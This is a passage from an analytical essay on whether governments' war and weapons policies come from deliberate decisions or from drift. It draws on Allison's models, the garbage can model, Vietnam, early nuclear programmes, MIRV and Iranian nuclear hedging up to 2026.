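He would also have to know whether the factions vote honestly. Under the first agenda, A can see that attack will lose the final vote to negotiation, which A likes least. If A votes for blockade instead of attack in the first round, blockade wins that round and then beats negotiation, so the same agenda leads to a different decision.

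By the full-access test, the answer exists if the chair has fixed the agenda and the factions have settled how they will vote. If the chair hasn't thought about the agenda yet, there may be no answer to find. This is a different kind of mystery from an undecided Putin, because every minister already knows what they want.

Such cycles may be uncommon. If three voters ranked three options at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6 percent, would produce one, though real ministers don't rank at random. The cycle here depends on faction C, which prefers both extremes to the middle, perhaps because it thinks a blockade would provoke the enemy without disarming him. If C ranked blockade second, blockade would beat both alternatives and the order of votes would not matter. But the order of choices can matter even without a formal vote. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking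 Allison's Models*, point out that an organisation's structure determines which officials compare which options, and in what order, so a different structure can lead to a different policy.

### Allison's models

The book they were rethinking grew out of work by the political scientist Graham Allison. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Allison (1968) used the crisis to criticize the habit of explaining what governments do as if one person had chosen it. He called this kind of explanation the rational policy model and offered two alternatives.

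In Graham Allison's organisational-process model, a government is a loose alliance of large organisations, each with its own routines. Leaders can choose among these routines but can seldom invent a new one in a crisis. Mao could send an army into Korea in October 1950 only because a trained army was already at the border. The best guess about what an organisation will do tomorrow is a slight variation on what it is doing today.

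The model can explain behaviour that makes no sense as a plan. The Soviet Union shipped missiles to Cuba secretly, but its crews built the launch sites without camouflage, in a layout that American photo analysts recognised. According to Allison, the crews built the sites as they always had at home, where they had no need to hide them. Someone who assumed a single planner might instead conclude that Khrushchev wanted the Americans to find the missiles.

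In Allison's bureaucratic-politics model, the people at the top of the organisations bargain with one another. The positions they take often follow from their jobs, so an admiral is likely to see a task for the navy. The government's action results from this bargaining and may be something none of them wanted. If so, a spy could learn what every official intended and still find no intention that matched what the government was about to do.

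Both models have problems as forecasting tools. Bendor and Hammond note that a few simple rules can produce complicated behaviour, and that knowing an organisation's rules does not tell you which one its officials will apply. They also object that Allison treated routines mainly as a constraint. Without routines, the Americans could hardly have photographed the missiles or run a blockade at a few days' notice. They call the bureaucratic-politics model an "analytical kitchen sink" because it has so many variables that almost any outcome would fit. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of the 1999 edition of Allison's book, Bernstein contends that it still fails to explain the crisis.

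Bendor and Hammond also separate two kinds of disagreement that Allison tended to treat as one. Officials may want different things, or they may want the same thing and disagree about how to get it. A spy who learns that a cabinet is arguing should try to find out which it is, because new evidence could quickly end a disagreement over means, while officials with different aims would probably have to bargain.

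### The garbage can

In Allison's bureaucratic-politics model, officials at least know what they want. In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, Cohen, March and Olsen (1972) considered organisations that have no consistent goals, don't understand their own methods well, and have members who drift in and out of meetings. They mainly had universities in mind, but thought almost any organisation is like this part of the time.

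"A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice" describes four streams that flow through such an organisation more or less independently: problems, which can be anything that bothers people; solutions, which people often have ready before they know of a problem to solve; participants, who have limited time; and occasions when the organisation is expected to decide something, such as whether to sign a contract. Each occasion is a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they are carrying.

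To see what would follow, Cohen and colleagues wrote a computer simulation with ten decision makers, ten choices and twenty problems. It ran for twenty periods, with one new choice and two new problems appearing in each of the first ten.

1. Each problem attached itself to the available choice that looked closest to being made.
2. Each decision maker put his energy into the choice that looked closest to being made, among those he was allowed to work on.
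3. The organisation made a choice once the energy spent on it, after a 40 percent deduction for inefficiency, was enough to deal with all the problems attached to it at that moment.

Cohen and colleagues describe three ways a choice can be made. In *resolution*, the decision makers work on its problems until they solve them. In *oversight*, they make the choice quickly, before any problem is attached to it. In *flight*, the problems move to a more attractive choice, and the first choice can then be made even though none of them has been solved.

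A government could make a military choice by flight, which means the choice is made once the disputes holding it up move elsewhere. Suppose a cabinet can't decide whether to send its fleet on an exercise near a disputed island because ministers keep raising the navy's budget and a quarrel with an ally. When the annual spending round begins, the ministers take those arguments there. At their next meeting they approve the exercise without having settled what it is for, so a foreign spy would find a signed order but no plan behind it.

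Cohen and colleagues varied the workload, the distribution of energy, and the rules about who could work on what, which gave 324 simulated situations. On average, the organisations made nine of their ten choices but left 12.3 of the twenty problems unsolved. Only 40 percent of the choices resolved any problems. Even under the lightest load, when the organisation had three times as much energy as its problems required, 45 percent of choices were made by flight or oversight. In organisations with a hierarchy, 86 percent of the important choices that came up early were made this way, compared with 54 percent of the unimportant choices that came up early.

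These numbers come from a very artificial model, and researchers who later rebuilt the program reported that it had failed to detect the three styles properly. Fioretti and Lomi (2008), in *The garbage can model of organizational choice*, reconstructed the simulation in a different form and found that some of the original results might be artefacts, but that the basic insights survived under a wide range of conditions. In *Garbage Can in the Lab*, Knudsen, Warglien and Yi put people in the place of the simulated decision makers, and most participants followed a strategy consistent with the model. These studies don't show how often cabinets go to war by flight or oversight, and ministers usually pay more attention to a war than professors do to a committee.

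### Decision accretion

In the garbage can model, the organisation still makes a choice at some moment, even if the choice has little to do with its problems. Carol Weiss, a sociologist who studied how officials use research, found organisations in which even that moment was hard to identify. *Knowledge Creep and Decision Accretion* (1980) draws on interviews with 155 officials in American mental health agencies. Many, including senior ones, did not think that they made decisions. They wrote memos, answered enquiries and revised drafts. Each step looked minor but ruled out some alternatives, until the agency had a policy that nobody remembered choosing.

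Someone with full access to such an agency would find dozens of small plans but no plan for the policy as a whole. That person might still see where the policy was heading, perhaps more clearly than the officials, who each saw only their own part of it.

Running a mental health agency is very different from fighting a war, and Carol Weiss's officials may also have understated their influence. The idea that a state can get into a major war through an accumulation of small steps has to be tested on a war, and the usual example is Vietnam.

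### Did the United States drift into Vietnam?

The steps were small at first. In 1950 Truman began helping to pay for France's war in Indochina. Eisenhower sent military advisers to South Vietnam, and fewer than a thousand were there when he left office. Kennedy raised the number to about 16,000. In February 1965, after guerrillas killed Americans at a base near Pleiku, Lyndon Johnson ordered air raids on the North, and in March these became a sustained campaign. The aircraft needed secure airfields, so on 8 March about 3,500 marines landed at Da Nang to guard one. On 1 April Johnson allowed them to go out and fight. About 184,000 American troops were in the country by the end of the year, and more than half a million in 1968.

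The historian Arthur Schlesinger, who had worked in Kennedy's White House, called this "the politics of inadvertence". In his view, officials at each stage reasonably believed that the next step would be the last needed.

Parts of the story also resemble the garbage can, because the bombing was a solution that existed before the occasion to use it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had drawn up a list of 94 bombing targets by the summer of 1964, months before anyone attacked Pleiku. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, later remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that if you missed one, another would come along. But Bundy's remark is also evidence against drift. If officials were waiting for a provocation to start bombing, they had something close to a conditional plan, and a spy could have found it.

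Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts made the fullest case against the drift account in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979). Gelb knew the files well because he had directed the Pentagon's secret history of the war. He and Betts argue that every president from Truman to Johnson thought he must not lose Vietnam to communism. Advisers often warned that the next step would probably not bring victory, but the presidents took it anyway because it was roughly the least they could do to avoid defeat for the time being. By the book's subtitle, *The System Worked*, Gelb and Betts mean that dissent and unwelcome forecasts reached the president, and that he chose a bad policy knowing its poor prospects.

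The documents from 1965 mostly support them. On 27 January Bundy wrote to Johnson that he and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, believed current policy could lead only to "disastrous defeat", and that the choice was between using more force and negotiating. On 1 July George Ball, the under secretary of state, urged Johnson to cut his losses. He warned that once American troops had suffered heavy casualties, the United States could not leave without humiliation. On 20 July McNamara set out three options, including withdrawal. He recommended increasing the number of troops to about 175,000, and said that another 100,000 might be necessary in 1966. Johnson discussed this with his advisers for a week and chose to expand the war.

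He then made it look like drift. On 28 July he announced an increase to 125,000 men and told a reporter that it did not imply "any change in policy whatever". Under the April directive recording the marines' new mission, officials were to avoid publicity and minimise any appearance of a sudden change. People rarely take such trouble to hide a step they consider trivial. A foreign analyst who relied on the newspapers would have thought the government was sliding into war, even though the President's papers would have shown a spy that he was choosing it.

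Gelb and Betts's argument has limits. A warning in the files does not show how seriously Johnson took it, and officials sometimes write gloomy memos to protect themselves. Also, no one in July 1965 decided to send half a million men. Johnson knew that he was starting a large war and that it would probably grow, but it did reach its eventual size step by step.

By the full-access test, a North Vietnamese spy in Washington in the summer of 1964 would have found no settled plan for an American ground war. He would have learned that Johnson was determined not to lose the South and that his advisers were already discussing what to bomb. From this he could have made a useful forecast that the Americans would probably do whatever they thought necessary to avoid defeat that year, and that they would have to do more each year because South Vietnam was getting weaker. By the end of July 1965, he would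 have found a decision to fight a ground war.

### When nobody stops it

Someone can usually stop a policy that is growing by small steps. Johnson could have refused to send the marines, and Congress could have refused to pay for them. So whenever someone says a policy drifted, a critic can object that the people in charge decided to let it happen.

This is right about July 1965, when Johnson had the option of withdrawing and rejected it, but it isn't right about every case. If nobody with the power to stop a policy has ever asked whether to stop it, nobody has decided to continue it. A minister who signs the fortieth small contract for a project may be thinking only about that contract. She is responsible for the project, and people may fairly blame her for not thinking about it as a whole, but a spy who reported that she had decided to build it would be wrong.

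Leaders who foresee the question and avoid it are a harder case. In the autumn of 1964 Johnson was running for re-election as the candidate of restraint, and he put off the main choices about Vietnam until after the vote. He had decided to wait, but that was not a decision to fight. Waiting can still narrow the choice, because stopping usually gets harder later, as Ball warned. By 1968 Johnson had as much authority to withdraw as in 1964, but he would have had to explain tens of thousands of American deaths.

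An intelligence officer can act on the objection by finding out who can stop the policy, whether anyone has asked that person whether to stop it, and what the answer was. If nobody has asked, the officer should report that, because the policy will probably continue until somebody does.

### How much does the president control?

Critics have also said from the start that Allison made presidents look weaker than they are. Bendor and Hammond ask why a president would need to bargain with officials he appointed and can dismiss. They quote Stephen Krasner, who argued that a president picks senior officials who share his values and can, when he takes an interest, force the bureaucracy to give him options. They also cite Robert Art's finding that only one or two of the president's main advisers questioned the need for force in Vietnam. If nearly everyone agreed, the policy can't have been an accidental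 result of their bargaining.

Allison's own case seems to count against him. If nobody had intended the blockade of Cuba, Kennedy should have preferred something else. Bendor and Hammond find no evidence of this in Allison's account, which suggests that Kennedy and his closest associates favoured the blockade. Dean Acheson, who had argued for an air strike, left a meeting with Kennedy in no doubt that Kennedy would decide. On this evidence, a Soviet spy in Washington that week would have learned more about American intentions by studying the President than by studying the bureaucracy.

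But Bendor and Hammond accept that subordinates have most influence when the president doesn't know that a problem exists, or that he ought to check how they are carrying out his orders. They cite Wilfrid Kohl's comparison of several models of how presidents deal with their subordinates, which found that bureaucratic politics flourished mostly when the president and his aides paid little attention to an issue or had no clear preference about it. Kennedy gave the missiles in Cuba his full attention for almost two weeks, but few presidents attend that closely to a technology programme that grows a little in each year's budget.

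## Weapons programmes that began with or without a decision

An army can attack within days of its leader's decision, but a new kind of weapon takes years to build. A foreign intelligence service therefore has much longer to discover the decision, if there was one. Historians usually give four of the first nuclear programmes a starting date: 9 October 1941 for the United States, 20 August 1945 for the Soviet Union, 8 January 1947 for Britain and 15 January 1955 for China. They have never agreed on a starting date for the French or Indian programmes, or for the American programme to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile.

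Each of the four dates marks an actual meeting or order, but the cases differ in how much the government had already settled by the day before.

### The United States, 1939–1942

American officials were looking into uranium two years before the first of these dates. A government committee on uranium met on 21 October 1939. As Smyth recounts in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the committee mentioned a bomb as one possibility in its report to President Roosevelt, but it asked for 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide to make measurements.

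At a meeting on 9 October 1941, Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, told Roosevelt that British scientists thought a uranium bomb was feasible. *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (1942) confirms the date. Roosevelt told him to find out as quickly as possible whether the United States could build a bomb, and at what cost. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt also told Bush not to start production without asking him again. Reed, a physicist who has worked through the project's papers, points out that the official historians Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson nevertheless place the fundamental decision at this meeting.

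Roosevelt had decided only to investigate. He had no settled plan to build a bomb, because he had expressly kept that decision for himself. If a German spy had reported on 10 October that the Americans were going to build one, the report would have been wrong at the time but correct soon afterwards.

Roosevelt approved the atomic bomb in stages, and historians disagree about which stage counts as the decision. He returned a report to Bush with a handwritten "OK", which most historians date to 19 January 1942, though Reed thinks the scrawled month may be June. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* treats a note of 11 March 1942 as the authorisation of the Manhattan Project, the army-led effort to build the weapon. His *Nuclear Secrecy Blog* dates the approval of full production to the middle of that year, when Roosevelt initialled an $85 million plan. On 28 December 1942 Roosevelt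 approved the full-scale plants. Bush's report itemised half a billion dollars for them, and the government eventually spent more than $2 billion. The Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb* concludes that "No single decision created the American atomic bomb project".

Roosevelt's decision to build the atomic bomb, the best-known presidential decision to build a new weapon, looks rather gradual up close, but it was still a real change. In December 1941 Vannevar Bush's organisation gave Ernest Lawrence $400,000 to continue working on one way of separating uranium. A year later the army was in charge and Roosevelt was paying for factories. Someone reading Roosevelt's papers would have found an intention to build a bomb by the summer of 1942, and by December it would have been hard to miss.

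### The Soviet Union, 1942–1945

The break was much sharper in Moscow. Soviet physicists stopped nuclear research when Germany invaded in June 1941, and Stalin's government restarted it on 28 September 1942. The State Defense Committee's *Decree No. 2352 cc* (1942) gave the Academy of Sciences until the following April to report whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. The archivists who published the decree call it the official start of the Soviet bomb project, but it started a laboratory and a feasibility study, and the country's leaders took only a mild interest in either.

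Soviet intelligence learned of its allies' work on the bomb years before the first test, but this changed very little. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of David Holloway's history of the Soviet project, says that a spy in London reported in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the British and American bombs, later told Moscow that the Americans planned a test for July 1945. Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the reports were disinformation meant to lure the Soviet Union into enormous waste.

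On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) that put Beria in charge of a Special Committee on atomic energy and the bomb. The commissar of munitions left his ministry to run the new atomic directorate. The committee got its own account at the State Bank and had ten days to list the institutes and factories it wanted to take over. Stalin forbade anyone outside the committee to ask about the work without special permission. He told Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director, "Ask for whatever you like."

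In April 1946 the Soviet government set up a weapons design bureau at Sarov, a settlement that then disappeared from Soviet maps. Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov note in *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project* that the bureau could build without an approved design or cost estimate. By 1950 the CIA thought that as many as 460,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb. Holloway's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* (2004) also puts the number in the hundreds of thousands, counting builders, many of whom were prisoners.

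The Soviet bomb programme is the clearest case of one that began with a decision. In July 1945 a reader with full access would have found a research project, some recent orders to mine more uranium, and leaders in no hurry. By the end of August he would have found a settled plan that was already rearranging the economy, but he could not have learned from it how quickly it would succeed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Three weeks later, before Washington had worked out what had happened, a CIA paper still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

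### Britain, 1945–1947

On 8 January 1947 Clement Attlee and five other ministers met as a committee called GEN 163 and agreed that Britain should do research and development on atomic weapons. The committee never met again. The National Archives' *Atomic Energy* (1947), the catalogue entry for the committee's papers, confirms the date.

By the meeting in January 1947, most of the people involved had assumed for over a year that Britain would make an atomic bomb. Within a month of Hiroshima, Attlee told ministers that the answer to an atomic bomb on London was an atomic bomb on another great city. That November Churchill said in Parliament that he took it as already agreed that Britain should make the bomb, and nobody challenged him. According to *What's the Context?* (2022), an essay on the British government's history blog, the January meeting "formalised what many had assumed". Ministers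 had already authorised a reactor to make plutonium, the metal in the Nagasaki bomb, on 18 December 1945, as the British Academy's *Chronology* records. They knew that a reactor's heat might also generate electricity, but that was a minor consideration.

The remaining dispute was partly about money. In October 1946 Hugh Dalton, the Chancellor, and Stafford Cripps, the trade minister, argued that the country could not afford a £30–40 million uranium enrichment plant. Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, insisted on a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it" and won. Neither Dalton nor Cripps was at the meeting in January. Attlee's government then hid about £100 million of spending so well that Churchill was amazed when he returned to office in 1951, according to the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*.

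The official minutes do not contain Bevin's remark. A scientific adviser who had attended the meeting repeated it on television in 1982. So a Soviet spy who had only the minutes would have missed the best evidence of how strongly the Foreign Secretary felt.

A spy with full access to the British government in December 1946 would have found ministers paying for plutonium and assuming that it would go into a bomb, but no order to design one. He could reasonably have reported that Britain intended to have the bomb. The order came in January 1947 and mattered most to the people who had to carry it out. Even so, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, William Penney, who was to lead the design, heard of the decision only in May and began assembling a team in June. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952.

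### China, 1955

*China Builds the Bomb* (1988), by John Lewis and Xue Litai, dates the Chinese decision to 15 January 1955, when Mao Zedong and other senior leaders met in Beijing to hear from the physicist Qian Sanqiang and the geologist Li Siguang. Zhou Enlai had questioned the two scientists the day before and written to Mao to prepare him. The scientists brought a piece of Chinese uranium ore, and the leaders took turns testing it with a Geiger counter. At the end of the meeting Mao approved a nuclear weapons programme.

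Before the meeting, China had a small physics institute, founded in 1950, and a recent find of uranium in Guangxi. It also had a strong motive, because American officials had hinted at using nuclear weapons in Korea and were making similar threats over islands near Taiwan. Afterwards three senior leaders took charge of the work, and a new ministry took over in 1956. China signed an agreement on uranium prospecting with the Soviet Union within days of the meeting, and in 1957 the Soviet Union promised to supply a sample bomb. It withdrew the promise in 1959, but China carried on and tested a bomb on 16 October 1964.

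The date is probably right, since Zhou's letter and the participants' memories agree. It is less certain exactly what the leaders committed to, because much of our knowledge of the conversation comes from recollections, and a country with so few physicists could hardly plan a bomb in detail. But they did create a national programme where there had been almost nothing.

### France: a bomb under five prime ministers

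France began work that could lead to a bomb before its government decided to build one. De Gaulle's government founded the atomic energy commission, the CEA, in October 1945, with no bomb in its programme. In 1952 the French parliament approved a five-year plan, sponsored by a junior minister named Félix Gaillard, for reactors at Marcoule that would produce plutonium. The government presented them as a source of future energy. The majority voted down an amendment by Communist deputies to rule out weapons, which kept a bomb possible without committing France to building one.

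Lawrence Scheinman, in *Atomic Energy Policy in France under the Fourth Republic* (1965), describes how a small group of CEA officials, officers and sympathetic politicians stayed in place and kept advancing the weapons option while governments fell every few months. Ministers seldom had time to form an atomic policy of their own. Pierre Guillaumat, who had run the CEA since 1951, was the most important member of the group.

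On 26 December 1954 the prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, held a large meeting about the bomb. Some participants left believing he had approved a secret programme, but he later said he had allowed only preparatory studies. Two days after the meeting the CEA set up a weapons office under the bland name Bureau of General Studies. Mendès France lost power about six weeks later.

His successor, Edgar Faure, announced that France would not make atomic weapons, but in May 1955 his own ministers signed an agreement that moved defence money to the CEA. Guy Mollet, who took office in 1956, had favoured a European atomic body that would have prevented a French bomb. He changed his mind, especially after the United States forced Britain and France to abandon their attack on Egypt that autumn. In November the defence ministry and the CEA agreed on preparations for a test.

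Gaillard, by then prime minister, signed an order in April 1958 to prepare a test for early 1960. His government fell within days. De Gaulle came back to power in June and kept the schedule, and France exploded a bomb in the Sahara on 13 February 1960.

Gaillard's order is a particularly bad guide to when France decided. By the time he signed it, engineers had been working on the weapon for about three years, and Marcoule was making the plutonium. He fixed a date for a test that the people under him already expected to carry out. A full-access reader of Faure's government in the summer of 1955 would have found a prime minister who publicly rejected the bomb, ministers who were paying for it, and an office that was designing it. He should have reported that France was likely to have a bomb within several years unless a prime minister stopped the work, and that French prime ministers didn't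 stay in office long.

### India before the test of 1974

India's programme advanced in a similar way, with even less written down. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who founded its atomic energy commission in 1948, acquired a research reactor from Canada and built a plant to extract plutonium from its spent fuel. Both had civilian purposes but were also necessary for a bomb. After China tested a nuclear bomb in October 1964, Bhabha said on the radio that a nuclear explosion might cost as little as $350,000. That figure excluded nearly everything India would need before it could carry one out.

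The prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, did not want a bomb, but that November he agreed to let Bhabha study "peaceful" explosions for uses such as digging a harbour. Both men died in January 1966. Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai, stopped the study. According to George Perkovich's *India's Nuclear Bomb* (1999), scientists at the Trombay laboratory resumed it within a couple of years, apparently without an order from any politician. Only about 75 of them worked on the device.

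In September 1972 Indira Gandhi visited Trombay and told the scientists to build a nuclear device, but to come back to her before testing it. Early in 1974 two of her closest advisers argued against a test, and she overruled them. The test took place on 18 May, and nobody has produced a written order for it.

Perkovich explains the timing largely by domestic politics and the scientists' ambitions. Itty Abraham, who wrote *The Making of the Indian Atomic Bomb* (1998), had earlier coined the term "strategic enclave" for the scientists and institutions that ran India's nuclear and missile work with little outside control. Abraham also objects to historians searching such programmes for the moment when a country chose the bomb. In his view, the ambivalence was real, since Bhabha's reactor stood for development, prestige and a possible weapon at once, and historians who ask which of these Bhabha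 "really" wanted assume that he had decided.

Abraham's objection works well for the years before 1972 but less well after Gandhi's visit, because she had asked for a nuclear device and got one. Yet India did not follow the test by building an arsenal, and did not test again until 1998. Gandhi had apparently decided on an explosion without deciding to make India a nuclear power, so a foreign analyst who inferred from the first decision that she had also made the other would have been about two decades early.

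### Several warheads on one missile

The United States developed its multiple-warhead missiles even more smoothly. In this system, called MIRV, a missile carries a small final stage with its own thrusters, known as the "bus". After the main engines have finished, the bus turns and adjusts its speed, releases a warhead towards one target, then manoeuvres again and releases the next towards another. Polaris, an earlier submarine missile, could carry three warheads, but they all fell around the same target.

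In *Making the MIRV* (1975), Ted Greenwood found that the MIRV had no single inventor and that it was not built for any single reason. Engineers in several companies and military offices arrived at the idea at about the same time in the early 1960s, partly because they were already building rocket stages that could put several satellites into different orbits. Air Force officers wanted to hit more targets after McNamara, as defence secretary, limited the number of missiles they could buy. McNamara liked MIRV because more warheads per missile helped him resist demands for more missiles. Others thought that many warheads would overwhelm any Soviet missile defence. They could all support the same hardware without agreeing on what it was for, so hardly anyone had a reason to force a debate.

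The money for multiple warheads came through existing missile programmes. The Navy needed a replacement for Polaris, and the Air Force was already improving its Minuteman missile. Flight tests started in August 1968. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution asking President Nixon to seek a halt to such weapons on both sides, but the programme was nearly finished, and the first multiple-warhead Minuteman missiles entered service that June. The Soviet Union deployed its own a few years later. Kissinger, who advised Nixon at the time, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world of such missiles would be like.

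For most of the 1960s, MIRV was one of the Cold War's best examples of decision accretion. A Soviet spy in McNamara's office in 1965 would have found approved budgets and enthusiastic engineers, but no paper weighing whether the United States should want both sides to have such weapons. Nixon's later choice to continue was a decision, because by then the Senate and the arms negotiators had raised the question.

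### Hymans: someone has to choose the bomb

The political scientist Jacques Hymans thinks this sort of history overstates the role of laboratories. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), he argues that nobody can calculate the results of going nuclear, which may include sanctions, a pre-emptive attack or the loss of an ally. Most leaders won't take that risk even when their scientists could do the work. The ones who do, he says, are oppositional nationalists, who see their nation as locked in conflict with a foreign enemy and as naturally that enemy's equal or superior. They want the bomb out of fear, and are proud enough to believe they can manage it.

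Hymans's strongest evidence is the number of countries that have stopped short of building nuclear weapons. Canada, West Germany, Japan and Sweden all had reactors, able physicists and ambitious atomic officials. If momentum were enough, several of them should have bombs today. Sweden did a lot of work on a weapon in the 1950s and 1960s and then gave it up.

Hymans reads the French case differently from Scheinman. He holds that Mendès France made the decision in December 1954. He also attributes India's real turning point to Atal Bihari Vajpayee, who ordered the 1998 tests within weeks of becoming prime minister, rather than to the 1974 test.

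This reading of France has trouble explaining why the programme continued after Faure publicly rejected the bomb a few months later. If the programme depended on a leader's choice, his rejection should have ended it. Hymans could answer, perhaps rightly, that Faure never tried to stop the work and made his announcement for show. But then the leader's contribution in 1955 was to let existing work continue, which is rather different from a leap in the dark.

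Both sides could be right about different stages. French and Indian officials brought their countries a long way towards a bomb without a leader's decision, but Hymans argues persuasively that the last stage usually needs one. An analyst watching an unfinished programme would want to know how much of the work belongs to that last stage. American and Israeli officials have argued about this in the case of Iran.

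### Iran and the option to build

Ariel Levite, an Israeli scholar and former nuclear official, gave the standard definition of nuclear hedging in a 2002 article. A hedging state keeps, or at least appears to keep, the ability to make nuclear weapons with its own technology within a few weeks to a few years. Japan is the usual peaceful example, and Iran is the most disputed one.

Much of the dispute comes from how uranium enrichment works. Out of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are of the light kind that sustains an explosion. Centrifuges remove the heavier atoms. At 60 percent enrichment, only about 5 of the original 993 heavier atoms remain with those 7. Reaching weapons grade, at 90 percent, requires removing only about 4 more. A country with a stock at 60 percent has therefore done roughly 99 percent of the enrichment work for a bomb, and can truthfully say it has made no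 weapons-grade uranium.

In 2005 the American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In the National Intelligence Estimate of November 2007, they judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons programme in the autumn of 2003, and with moderate confidence that it had not restarted it by mid-2007. They did not know whether Iran then intended to build a bomb, but thought that it was at least keeping the option open. A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret enrichment, excluding the centrifuges that Iran had declared. Critics complained that this left out the slowest part of making a bomb. The estimate gave 2010 to 2015 as the likely period in which Iran could have enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb.

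The agencies kept to this distinction for almost eighteen years. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress in 2012 that Iran had the capacity to build a nuclear weapon eventually and that the central question was whether it had the political will to do so. Under the nuclear agreement of 2015, Iran accepted limits that kept it about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. President Trump left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent in 2021. On 25 March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, testified that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Ali Khamenei, the Supreme Leader, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She added that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a country without nuclear weapons.

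If the American judgement was right, Khamenei had settled on a policy of not building a bomb for now while staying able to build one, so calling Iran undecided in this period is slightly misleading. He had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons, and many American officials believed his reluctance was sincere, according to *Američke obavještajne službe tvrde*, an account of American intelligence reporting in the Bosnian newspaper Avaz. A full-access reader would have found an intention to hedge. Whether Khamenei would one day abandon that policy was still a mystery.

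### Did it matter that nobody had given the order?

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and American aircraft and missiles hit three of them on 22 June. When a reporter reminded Trump of Gabbard's testimony, he said he did not care what she had said, and that Iran had been very close to a bomb. In the ten days from 10 June, named officials gave four different estimates of how close Iran was, and CNN attributed a fifth to American intelligence.

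| Who | How long | Until Iran has | What the figure assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Michael Kurilla, US commander for the region, 10 June | About a week | Its first 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium | Iran uses its existing stock and centrifuges and nobody interrupts |
| Benjamin Netanyahu, Israeli prime minister, 13 June | A few months to a year | A nuclear weapon | Iran has already taken steps to turn its uranium into a weapon |
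| American intelligence, according to CNN, 17 June | Up to three years | A weapon it can deliver to a target of its choice | The weapon must work and survive delivery |
| Karoline Leavitt, White House press secretary, 19 June | A couple of weeks | A finished weapon | Iran has everything it needs except an order |
| Tulsi Gabbard, 20 June | Weeks to months | A nuclear weapon | Iran decides to finish the assembly |

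Most of these figures are compatible because they measure different things. Enriching the uranium would have been quick, but engineers would then have had to turn uranium gas into metal, shape it, and surround it with explosives that compress it evenly. A crude device for an underground test or delivery by truck takes less time to build than a warhead that can survive a missile flight. Leavitt's figure is the hardest to reconcile with the rest because it requires Iran to have already finished nearly all of that work, which the American agencies had not said in public.

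People who think the missing order did not matter have a serious argument. If Khamenei could have had a bomb a few weeks after deciding to build one, his decision would have been almost useless as a warning. Within those weeks, a spy would have had to learn of it, get word out and persuade a sceptical government. On this view, a rival's intention matters less the closer the rival gets to a bomb, and a threatened country should act on the rival's capability.

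But the argument depends on the shortest estimates of how long a weapon would take to build. If a usable weapon was a year or more away, there was time to find out about an order and respond. Khamenei had also gone more than twenty years without giving that order, through sanctions, sabotage and the assassination of Iranian scientists. That record should count heavily against a claim that he was about to give it, though it doesn't prove he never would have. Bombing a hedging state can also give its leaders a reason to build a weapon that they previously lacked.

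The other side could fairly reply that a hedging government can shorten the time it needs to build a bomb without deciding to build one. In February 2025 *The New York Times* reported that, according to American intelligence, a group of Iranian scientists was looking for a faster, cruder way to make a bomb in case the leadership asked for one. Each such shortcut makes a finding of "no decision" less reassuring, even though the finding remains true. An agency that reports that leaders have not ordered a bomb should therefore state, in the same sentence, how long the remaining work would take and whether anyone is shortening it.

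### A new leader in Tehran

The judgement about authorisation had always been about one man, Ali Khamenei. American and Israeli strikes killed him on 28 February 2026, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him in March.

In July *The New York Times* reported American intelligence's assessment of the views of Iran's new leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, and other outlets described that assessment differently. Israel National News' *US intelligence* (2026) described him as "more open" to acquiring nuclear weapons than his father. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons* described him as more interested in acquiring one. According to the headline of Ynet's *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026), he was already pursuing one. Being open to a bomb is at most a disposition, while pursuing one suggests he has begun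 to carry out a plan.

The fuller account in Avaz supports the weaker readings. American officials said that Iran had not restarted its nuclear programme. Most of what they knew about Mojtaba Khamenei's opinions dated from before the war, and he had since been badly wounded and cut back his communications. They also thought that he lacked his father's authority, in which case his own wishes might not settle the matter. Iran had moved at least some of its centrifuges into a complex deep under a mountain in central Iran that the Americans call Pickaxe Mountain. That could be a first step towards enriching again, but the officials thought Iran mainly wanted to protect the machines from American bombs.

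The short timelines estimated in June 2025 no longer apply directly, because they assumed working enrichment plants. First assessments of that month's strikes suggested they had delayed Iran's programme by only months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years. Iran's stock of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for around ten weapons if enriched further, may lie under the rubble, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of October reporting by the *Financial Times*. The summary found no sign of a final decision to change Iran's nuclear doctrine, although politicians were openly calling for a bomb.

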